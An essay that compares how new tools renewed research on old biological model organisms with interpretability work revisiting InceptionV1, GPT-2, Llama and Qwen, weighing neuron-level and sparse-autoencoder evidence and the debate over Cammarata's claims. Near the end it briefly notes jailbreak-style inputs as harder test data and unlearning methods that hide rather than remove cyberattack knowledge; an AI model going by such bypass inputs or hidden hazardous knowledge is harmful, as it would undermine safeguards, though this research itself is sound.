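Isobel Ronai studied eight techniques that biologists had adapted from natural processes, including DNA sequencing, GFP, RNA interference and CRISPR. She argues that each developed in four phases:

1. Biologists notice an unusual phenomenon in a living thing, usually without knowing what it is for.
2. They identify its "triggers", meaning the molecule that does the work and whatever directs that molecule to its target.
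3. They use the triggers to produce an effect of their own choosing.
4. They refine the technique and extend it to other species.

In 1990, researchers tried to deepen the colour of petunias by making the plants produce more RNA from a pigment gene, but the flowers came out paler because the gene had been silenced. In 1998, Fire and Mello identified double-stranded RNA as a trigger of such silencing and, in the same paper, used it to silence chosen worm genes. Biologists did not identify the protein complex that destroys the silenced gene's messenger RNA until 2000, but the technique already worked because worm cells contain that complex. By 2001, another team had adapted the technique to mammalian cells, where long double-stranded RNA had set off an immune response.

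The table uses Ronai's dates for the first three phases.

| Technique | Phenomenon noticed | Triggers identified | First use as a technique | Years from notice to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 1953, DNA's structure suggests how cells copy it | 1956, copying enzyme; 1969, altered letters that stop copying | 1977 | 24 |
| GFP | 1955, green glow in a jellyfish | 1962, protein; 1992, gene | 1994 | 39 |
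| RNA interference | 1990, pale petunias | 1998, double-stranded RNA | 1998 | 8 |
| CRISPR | 1987, repeated sequences in *E. coli* DNA | 2002, genes for Cas proteins; 2008 and 2012, guide RNAs | 2012 | 25 |

GFP, RNA interference and CRISPR all came from research on living things. Fire and Mello identified the trigger for RNA interference in the worm, where the technique went on to renew research. But GFP came from a jellyfish and CRISPR from the defences of bacteria, so worm and zebrafish biologists would not have found these tools by studying their own animals more closely. Both groups depended on people who were studying other species for other reasons.

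Ronai's account is better at describing how successful techniques developed than at predicting new ones. She chose eight that had led to Nobel Prizes, so her study can't show how often an odd phenomenon turns into a tool. The order of the phases was also partly inevitable, since nobody can use a natural process before noticing it. Single-cell sequencing, which is not among the eight, uses enzymes from nature, but researchers designed the method of splitting and remixing cells to give each one a pair of barcodes.

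### Tools that needed other tools

Ronai also argues that molecular techniques build on one another. The five tools did so in several ways, some more important than others.

| Tool | Earlier tool | What it was for | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFP | Sequencing | Copying only the part of the jellyfish gene that encodes the protein | Yes, for Chalfie's method |
| RNA interference | Sequencing | Making RNA that matches a chosen gene | Yes |
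| RNA interference | GFP | Showing that silencing works inside individual cells | No, but helpful |
| CRISPR | Sequencing | Finding the bacterial system and designing guide RNAs | Yes |
| Single-cell methods | Sequencing | Reading each cell's RNA and matching it to genes | Yes |
| Single-cell methods | GFP and other fluorescent proteins | Sorting out rare neurons and checking their identity | For some neuron types |
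| Single-cell methods | CRISPR | Adding reporters to confirm where a gene is active | No, but helpful |

Sequencing was the only one of the five tools that did not need any of the others, although it used a copying enzyme from *E. coli*. The other four all needed some sequence data to work as they did. The amount varied a lot. A laboratory could silence one worm gene if it knew that gene's sequence, but the Cambridge library required nearly the whole genome.

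Part of what RNA interference, CRISPR and single-cell methods achieved in the worm depended on the earlier sequencing of its genome. If biologists had never managed to sequence whole genomes cheaply, most of the later bursts would have been much smaller, so the five bursts are not independent evidence that new tools renew research on old organisms.

### Interested witnesses

Much of the praise for strain collections and databases comes from people who run them. Ambros and colleagues write that studies of the worm "would not be possible without" these resources. Six of the paper's eleven authors are Nobel laureates, but five of the eleven hold the grants that pay for the strain centre, WormBase or WormAtlas.

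That claim is too strong. Brenner published his first screen five years before the strain centre opened, and Fire and Mello published their discovery two years before WormBase got its name, though its predecessor already existed. The 30,000 requests a year are better evidence, because laboratories have little reason to request strains they don't need, but the requests show only that the centre is useful. Without it, laboratories would probably have sent strains to one another, as some did before 1979, with more delay and a greater risk of losing them.

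Large collections can also be a result of success. Quanta Magazine's *Biology's Search for New Model Organisms* (2016) describes a feedback loop in which researchers invented tools for a species, the tools attracted more researchers, and those researchers made more tools. Requests to the strain centre grew from 15 a year to 30,000 while worm research was expanding, so we can't tell from this growth which caused the other. The *unc-4* mutant and the images of the male tail are more convincing evidence because they existed long before the methods used to interpret them.

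### Forgotten organisms

Burian (1993), in *How the Choice of Experimental Organism Matters*, warns that scientists and historians tend to "dwell on success stories". Suppose that 100 species had good collections and new tools renewed research on ten of them. Historians would credit the collections in all ten cases, and few people would write about the other 90. A fair test would compare species with and without such resources, including those that biologists gave up on, but nobody seems to have done this.

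Burian gives several examples of unlucky choices of organism. Gregor Mendel tried and failed to confirm in hawkweed the rules of inheritance he had found in peas. Hugo de Vries based a mistaken theory of mutation on the evening primrose, whose chromosomes are very unusual. In the late 1940s Piotr Slonimski, who later coordinated the work on yeast gene function, tried to move the nuclei of mature cells into sea urchin eggs to see whether they could still produce every type of cell. The eggs rejected them. Other researchers made similar transplants work in frogs a few years later, but according to Slonimski nobody solved the problem in sea urchins until the 1980s. The question and method were much the same in both animals, so having a good tool was not enough.

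Burian argues that an organism is the right choice only for a time, because its value depends on the techniques available. A neglected organism can therefore become useful again. He singles out only one study of an abandoned animal, the planarian, which biologists had worked on early in the twentieth century. The first results from RNA interference in planarians appeared in print six years after his article.

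## An image model studied again: InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google researchers published in 2014. It has about 10,000 neurons and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, around a hundred of which are breeds of dog. Engineers replaced it with better networks long ago, but interpretability researchers keep returning to it with new tools, so it is one of the closest things in AI to a model organism like the laboratory worm.

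InceptionV1's layers, which have names such as mixed3b and mixed4e, run in order from the picture to the output. The network applies each neuron to the patch of the picture at every position, so each neuron produces a grid of activations.

### One neuron at a time

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues tried to explain the network neuron by neuron. Their main tool was feature visualisation, in which software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, so the picture is causal evidence. The researchers also looked at the training photographs that activated each neuron most.

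For a family of neurons in mixed3b, both methods produced curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron preferred a different angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the activation of one neuron fell as the activation of the neuron for the next angle rose. The weights were also consistent with curve detection. A curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and these weights trace out a curve on a 5×5 grid. The researchers then set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, concluded that the neurons had no meaningful second function and that they "collectively span all orientations of curves".

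Neuron 55 in mixed4e, usually written 4e:55, was much harder to explain. It responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that cats and cars shared some subtle feature, because the visualisation contained eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Neurons like this make circuits difficult to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

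The team's explanation came from a different circuit. One neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so difficulty telling them from dogs could not explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues suggested that the mixing saved neurons. A photograph seldom contains both a car and a dog, so later layers could distinguish them by the pattern of activations. The team called this superposition, two years before Elhage and colleagues studied it in toy networks.

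### Curve detectors that no single neuron shows

Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of the same network. The autoencoders' dictionaries had twice as many entries as neurons in the first layer and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton trained on 5 billion activations in total, sampled from ten positions in each training photograph. The sampling favoured positions with large activations because most of a picture is background.

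Gorton tested the features from mixed3b with drawn curves of many angles and sizes, the same method the 2020 team had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that no single curve neuron covered, although combinations of neurons covered several of these angles.

The autoencoder also split up a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. It produced one feature for each curve and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

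Gorton took care to study the same network as the 2020 team, because the same weights can give different results in different software. A widely used version of InceptionV1 had small errors in one type of layer that significantly changed the model's behaviour, and Gorton corrected them before studying the model.

The curve result passes the year-before test, though not easily. If researchers had known which angle was missing, they could have drawn curves at that angle and fitted a combination of neurons that responded to them. But a combination of enough neurons can be fitted to almost anything, so success would have proved little. The autoencoder found these combinations without being trained to look for curves, which is better evidence that they matter. I would therefore call this a small reopening, because researchers learned something new from old weights about the neurons they understood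 best.

Gorton gives examples of features rather than a systematic survey, and does not test whether later layers use them. A useful control would be to train the same autoencoders on an InceptionV1 with random weights, because automatic label scores did not reliably distinguish trained transformers from random ones in a similar test.

### What the branches do

Each of the "mixed" layers splits into parallel branches that look at patches of different sizes, such as 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, and then joins their outputs. By 2021 researchers had noticed that the curve detectors in mixed3b cluster in the 5×5 branch. Polysemantic neurons made it hard to tell what the branches of later layers specialised in.

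Gorton at first trained on only one branch of mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. But in a later experiment on the whole layer, even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch, so an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features that several branches share.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, therefore trained autoencoders on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders keep the 32 most active features at each position and set the rest to zero. Each dictionary had 16 times as many entries as its input had numbers, and each autoencoder trained on about a billion activations. The design was meant to avoid the common problem of many entries never becoming active.

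The 5×5 branch specialised in complex shapes in mixed4a, as earlier researchers had guessed. In mixed4b it specialised in animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left. Mixed4c had a mixture of poses and general animal features, while mixed4d and mixed4e had features for particular kinds of animal, including dog breeds. Colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on the 1×1 branch. In the same layer, features for animal parts mostly had 40% to 60% of their weight on the 5×5 branch, which is a lot for one of the smaller branches.

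Bozoukov also used ablation to trace a circuit through three layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b contributed to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. That feature affected features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs in mixed4d.

The new tool gave a first answer to the several-year-old question about branches, which studies of single neurons had not answered. The answer is rough because Bozoukov presents selected examples and no full classification. Bozoukov also used the software library whose errors Gorton had corrected, and does not mention a check against the original model. The work extends Gorton's approach to other layers but does not repeat the curve experiment.

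### Cammarata changes his mind

Cammarata, who helped find the car circuit, now works at the AI company Goodfire. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In his view, faults in the network's design overloaded its later layers, and weak tools made those layers look even less coherent than they were. He presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

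Two Chinese news reports give more detail about the experiments: DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) and 高's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). Only some of the experiments used the original weights.

| Network | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Original | New explanations of 4e:55 and the car circuit |
| InceptionV1's original design | Retrained | Deep layers still messy, but the least clear neurons had spread into related things |
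| The same design with mixed3b cut from 480 neurons to 10 | Retrained | Ten clear neurons with broader meanings |
| Modern design, similar size, same training data | New | 99–100% of last-layer neurons easily interpretable |
| Modern design in sizes that differ up to 300-fold | New | Broadly interpretable at every size |

On Cammarata's new account, neuron 4e:55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards, as found in cat and fox faces, car fronts, some flames and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round shapes lower its activation. Cammarata attributes the whiskers and fur that often appeared in older visualisations to the many cats and dogs in the training set. He adjusted the method to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked for whatever lowered its activation most.

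This contradicts the 2020 article, which had ruled out a shared feature. Whiskers may have raised the activation because they fan out rather than because they belong to a cat. If so, the cat in the picture was partly a product of the tool, like the MreB helix that came from a fluorescent tag. An explanation based on the V shape also has to account for the cat legs in the original description.

Better visualisation may have suggested the V shape, but it was not needed to test the idea. A laboratory that had thought of it in 2019 could have drawn Vs and shown them to the network, as the 2020 team did with curves. By the year-before test, this is a reinterpretation rather than a reopening, because only the idea was missing. Frozen weights still helped, because Cammarata could study the exact neuron he had misjudged.

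The car circuit also has a new explanation. According to 高, AI agents traced the signal, ablated parts of the circuit, and found that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. The car signal passes through them and continues to both the car and the dog circuits. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to hide the car. He says this circuit was the only example he saw, and that he knows of no other published one. That is a serious problem for the 2020 argument, which relied on this circuit, but the new explanation depended more on tracing and ablation than on any recent invention.

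The experiment with ten neurons is weaker evidence than it looks. Cammarata expected superposition to fill such a small layer with unrelated mixtures. Instead, one neuron covered curves and rings that ten separate detectors had covered before, and two others covered circles. But superposition works best in large layers, because the number of patterns that barely overlap grows very quickly with the number of neurons. Ten neurons allow few such patterns, so a network might do better to keep a few broad concepts and drop the rest. The result therefore doesn't show what happened in the original layer of 480 neurons.

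### New strains

The figure of 99–100% comes from networks that did not exist when researchers first studied InceptionV1. At that time, they estimated that only about 5% of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. The share in InceptionV1 itself reportedly also rose a great deal with the new tools, but the size of the rise is not reported. That figure matters most for reopening research on old models, because it would show how much the tools alone achieved on the old weights.

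The altered networks are more like new mutant strains. A geneticist learns about a gene by comparing a mutant worm with its parent, which should differ in as little else as possible. Cammarata's equivalent of the parent is the original design, retrained. Its deep layers stayed messy, so new training and modern tools can't fully explain the clean ones in the altered networks, and the design probably matters.

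However, DeepTech深科技 identifies the clean network as a ConvNeXt, a modern design that differs from InceptionV1 in several ways. One difference is its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can pass the layer unchanged. A ConvNeXt may be less like a mutant of InceptionV1 than like another species raised on the same food. Researchers could add the changes to InceptionV1 one at a time to find out which one clears up the last layer.

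Even then, a clean new network would not show why the old one was messy. In InceptionV1, anything a later layer needs has to pass through the neurons of every earlier layer. Residual connections remove that requirement. A supporter of superposition could therefore say that the old network overlapped unrelated concepts because it had too few neurons, and that the new one no longer needs to. Cammarata agrees that the later layers were overloaded, but thinks an overloaded neuron spreads into neighbouring concepts rather than unrelated ones, as when one car neuron in a small network covers many kinds of car.

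DeepTech深科技 reported on 16 October that nobody had independently repeated the work. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) came out in November, but it is about language models and Cammarata is one of its authors, so it is not an independent check on the image results. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's conclusions, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

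### An experiment that could decide

Results from sparse autoencoders suggested that InceptionV1 stores some concepts in combinations of neurons. Cammarata's results suggest that individual neurons are the right units to study. According to 高, he also found that autoencoder features responded to a range of things several times broader than the neurons did, and he suspects that many such features are artefacts. Gorton's example features responded to a narrower range than the neurons did. The two may have measured different layers in different ways. Gorton studied early layers, while most of Cammarata's objections concern late ones.

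Both could also be partly right. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can have several meanings without the network storing more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose that cats raise the activations of two neurons, while cars raise the first and lower the second. Each neuron responds to both cats and cars, but there are only two concepts and two neurons. An autoencoder that separated the two concepts would be correct, but superposition would not be the reason the neurons had mixed meanings. The size of Gorton's dictionary can't show whether the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, because Gorton chose that size. Cammarata himself accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

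A better test would check whether later layers depend on the exact pattern. Suppose the car detector adds 3, 1 and 2 to the activations of three dog neurons. A researcher could intervene during a run and add 1, 2 and 3 instead, which changes the pattern but keeps the total at 6. A later neuron with weights of 1, −1 and 0 on those three neurons would go from 3 − 1 = 2 to 1 − 2 = −1, which the network replaces with zero. A neuron that only adds the three would receive 6 both times.

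If superposition is right, shuffling the pattern in real car photographs should make the network much worse at recognising cars, while equally large changes that leave the pattern intact should have little effect. If Cammarata is right, the proportions should hardly matter as long as the neurons still indicate something facing the camera, and cars seen from the side should barely activate them. The same intervention would work on Gorton's curve features. There it would test whether circle and spiral detectors in the next layer stop responding to curves at the missing angles.

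For 4e:55, a researcher could compare the unit's responses to plain V shapes and to photographs of cats edited to have round outlines but keep their eyes and whiskers. The 2020 explanation predicts a strong response to the cats, while Cammarata's predicts one to the Vs. All these tests would use the original weights, and an outside group could write down both sets of predictions before running the tests.

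## Language models studied again: GPT-2, Llama and Qwen

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million weights, very few by current standards, and runs on a laptop. Interpretability researchers still use it because it is convenient and already closely studied, much as geneticists still use yeast. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are newer families of models with public weights. Researchers have applied new tools to all three, but only some of the results show that there was more to learn from old weights.

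A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, GPT-2 small keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream, and each of its 12 layers reads these numbers and adds to their values. Every layer has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, followed by neurons that process each token separately.

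### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which attention heads in GPT-2 small produce this answer. The circuit has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring that information to the last word, "to", and steer later heads away from "John".
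3. Name-mover heads copy an earlier name into the prediction. With "John" suppressed, they copy "Mary".

When the team switched off the name movers, backup heads that normally contribute little took over, much as one yeast gene can make up for the loss of its near-copy.

GPT-2 was three years old by then, but nobody had explained this behaviour before, so the circuit was a first finding rather than a return to an old one. Because the circuit left the task partly understood, researchers later tried new tools on it, as Chalfie had tested GFP in the touch cells.

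### What the heads do in other sentences

The name circuit describes what certain heads do in one kind of sentence. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what else all 144 heads do. They joined the outputs of the 12 heads in each layer and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result, so that one feature could combine output from several heads. Then they split each feature into 12 parts, one per head, and used the size of each part to estimate that head's share of the feature. If three heads have parts of size 6, 3 and 1 and the rest have zero, the first head's share is 60%.

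For every head, the researchers examined the ten features in which it had the largest share. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. A name such as "name mover" therefore probably describes only part of what a head does.

The features also helped explain why models have many induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If "blackboard" appeared a few lines ago and the current token is "black", an induction head makes "board" more likely. These heads had seemed redundant, but the features suggested that some respond mainly when a long stretch of text matches and others when only a short one does. Further tests confirmed the difference. The team also found features that influence the answer in the name circuit, and used them to fill a gap in the 2022 account.

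The translation into features was imperfect. When the researchers replaced a layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept between 76% and 99% of the benefit that the real output gives to its predictions. The researchers examined only 30 features per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable.

The induction result fails the year-before test because researchers who had thought of the question could have studied it without an autoencoder, by repeating passages of different lengths and recording how each head responded. The survey of all 144 heads has a stronger case for passing. Researchers could already check a head for a role they had in mind, but they had no practical way to list the heads' unrelated roles without knowing beforehand what to look for.

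### The wrong kind of key

GPT-2 small gets the name right about 80% of the time. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (May 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for what distinguishes the failures. They generated 300 sentences with different names, places and objects, and recorded 24,576 features in the middle of the network for each sentence. The run took about ten minutes on a laptop.

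Feature 17,491 was the one most closely associated with failure. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features and their descriptions, links it to encryption and security keys. None of the sentences were about encryption, but in some of them John gave Mary "the keys".

| Object in the sentence | Sentences | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| Any of seven others | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |
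| **All** | **300** | **61** | **20.3%** |

The researchers tested whether the model failed because it confused door keys with cryptographic keys, and this disrupted the name circuit. They removed the feature from the residual stream in all 45 sentences. The model had been right in three of them and was now right in two, so the feature did not seem to be causing the failures. However, several other features tracked failure almost as closely and may have had the same effect once this one was removed.

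The feature's first place in the ranking was also unstable. The researchers repeated the audit with five sets of sentences. The model failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" sentences in every set, but feature 17,491 came first in only one. In the original set, the ten highest-ranked features had very similar scores, so changing a few sentences could easily reorder them. A simple statistical model that used the 768 raw numbers in the residual stream predicted failure as well as one that used the best 100 features.

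The failures may have little to do with the name circuit. The audit counted an answer as correct only if the first word was the right name. "The keys to the" is a common phrase, so a model that continued "John gave the keys to" with "the" would have failed even if it gave "Mary" a much higher probability than "John". Comparing the probabilities of the two names would separate these failures from those in which the wrong name was more likely.

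The effect of "the keys" was a new fact about a seven-year-old model, but a table of failures by object would have shown it in 2022 without an autoencoder. The autoencoder drew attention to the right word, but the autoencoder's label suggested a cause that the researchers' test did not support.

### Different autoencoders, different features

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such mistakes to a famous one in brain research. In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. An audit of 24,576 features could go wrong in the same way, since a 5% threshold would let through about 1,229 of them by chance. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi corrected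 for this, and 146 features passed. The correction removes chance results, but it can't show whether a real association is causal.

Méloux and colleagues add that even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, just as autoencoders can. They also ask whether the data are enough to single out one explanation. For autoencoders, the data often seem not to be enough. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, different runs shared only about 30% of their features. The overlap was greater for some types of autoencoder than for others.

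Two different dictionaries can both be useful. One might have entries for dogs and for law, while another also has an entry for lawsuits about dogs, and both could reconstruct the same activations. The claim that GPT-2 has a feature for cryptographic keys is therefore partly a claim about the autoencoder used to find it. A frozen model's neurons, by contrast, are in the file and are the same for everyone who opens it.

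### Describing neurons automatically

Even GPT-2 small has too many neurons for people to examine one by one. In 2023, an OpenAI team working on a project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and proposed a description. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real values. Cammarata reports that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

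A score may be low because the neuron responds to unrelated things, the description is poor, or the model making the predictions misuses a good description. The 1.7% therefore depends as much on the tools of 2023 as on GPT-2 XL.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the method cheaper by training a small model to write the descriptions. They published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and these were about as good as a human expert's on automatic measures. The descriptions cover the text that activates a neuron, but not the neuron's effect on what the model writes next.

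### The return to single neurons

Interest in neurons revived before Cammarata's essay of October 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that language model neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. A main reason for using autoencoders had been the belief that neurons were too tangled for circuit tracing.

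Cammarata's own figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B and is for "poles" rather than neurons. A neuron in a model like Qwen computes two totals, one of which acts as a gate for the other, and multiplies them. If the gate is 3 and the other total is −2, the activation is about −6. Strong activations can therefore be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are unexplained.

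The 1.7% and 90% figures for interpretability are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and tests and count different things. The 1.7% is a share of whole neurons, while the 90% is a share of poles. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and those two jobs may be unrelated. The 2023 team measured how well a description predicted activations, while Cammarata's audits count a pole's main jobs, so a neuron could score poorly on the 2023 test even if it had a single job, because GPT-4 failed to describe that job.

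The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. An automatic tool had listed some unrelated jobs for this neuron, but often the neuron was detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it only looked at earlier words. Cammarata says the percentage changes with the threshold for weak activations and is only a rough guide. A sufficiently broad label can make almost any neuron look coherent, so a stricter test is whether the label predicts anything.

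Tigges and colleagues ran tests of that kind in November on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router chooses a few experts for each token. For each token, the team kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%.

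So most of the neurons in the chosen experts matter little for any one token. That makes the model easier to study, but it doesn't show that the remaining neurons have clear meanings, since a neuron active on few tokens could still respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore had AI agents describe each neuron they examined, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

| Task, given only the description | Result |
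|---|---|
| Distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Predict strong activations token by token, and use them in place of the real ones | Repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first task is fairly easy because random text is seldom close to the neuron's subject. The third is more convincing because the descriptions led to stronger responses than any the researchers had observed. Even so, the descriptions work best for strong activations, which have most of the influence. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. For instance, one neuron that mainly concerns Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

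### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study a neuron's output instead of the text that activates it. A neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read that list with a tool called the J-lens, which shows which concepts or words the neuron contributes.

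One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it pushes the model's prediction toward "John". The neuron's automatically generated description from 2024 does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This differs from Cammarata's claim, because the "John" neuron passes their test even though the two Johns have nothing in common except a name. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though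 these neurons generally represented related concepts.

### The critics

MIT Technology Review reported several objections to Cammarata's essay in October. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. That view was reasonable, since the essay was based on preliminary audits. The November papers reported more of the missing tests, but one team's results on one model can't settle a claim about language models in general.

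Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two measure different things. Someone could know what every neuron does and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer, just as biologists with a complete list of yeast genes did not know how a yeast cell works.

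Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far and that the findings were not a full solution, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

Nanda's view fits a change of direction his team described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards methods that solve particular safety problems. By that standard, the results for neurons are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons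 were about as good as trained methods.

The most detailed challenge came on 28 November, when *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar sparsity test on 23 open models. The test measured how many neurons each model needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many per token. The number needed also rose with model size in the other three families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

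| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These results make Hilton's point more concrete. A full explanation of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would have to cover about 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect label. The results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main function, because the team did not test what the neurons mean.

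inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one group of neurons untouched, the shared expert that is active for every token. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If the test instead ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss. The team has asked Goodfire for corrections and plans to test the 90% figure next.

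The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what Goodfire's test data contained and suggests harder material, such as nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works for ordinary text may fail on such inputs, which are often the ones people most want explained.

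### Old weights and newer models

The Qwen results can't show how much new tools revealed about old weights, because there is no comparable earlier survey of the same models. A careful researcher might have found their neurons just as clear when the models were released. Newer designs may also produce clearer neurons, as Cammarata believes happened when image networks improved on InceptionV1.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provides a better comparison because researchers described the same neurons in 2024 and again in 2026. The J-lens showed what the "John" neuron contributes, which the earlier description had missed. This is only partly a case of a new tool reopening research, because researchers had been translating neurons' outputs into words since at least 2022, and the "John" neuron is in one of the last layers, where the older method works best. Researchers who knew which neuron to examine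 could probably have found the name in 2024. The J-lens likely has a greater advantage in the early layers, whose outputs are harder to translate because many later layers still act on them.

Shone and Dunlap also studied models that other researchers had altered to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to explain how. The altered models are not the original frozen ones, but their weights were already public when Shone and Dunlap studied them.

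To separate the effect of better tools from that of newer models, researchers could run the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL and score Qwen3-32B by the 2023 method. If the audit found one main job for most poles in GPT-2 XL, much of the apparent confusion in 2023 would have come from the tools. If GPT-2 XL still looked confused while Qwen did well on both tests, the improvement would be mostly due to the newer model. The audit should also include a copy of each model with random weights, to check that the method does not find clear jobs in an untrained model. Even a large gain on GPT-2 XL would depend partly on newer AI, because the tools that describe neurons are language models, and this matters for what researchers could learn during a pause.

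## The argument from organisms to frozen models, premise by premise

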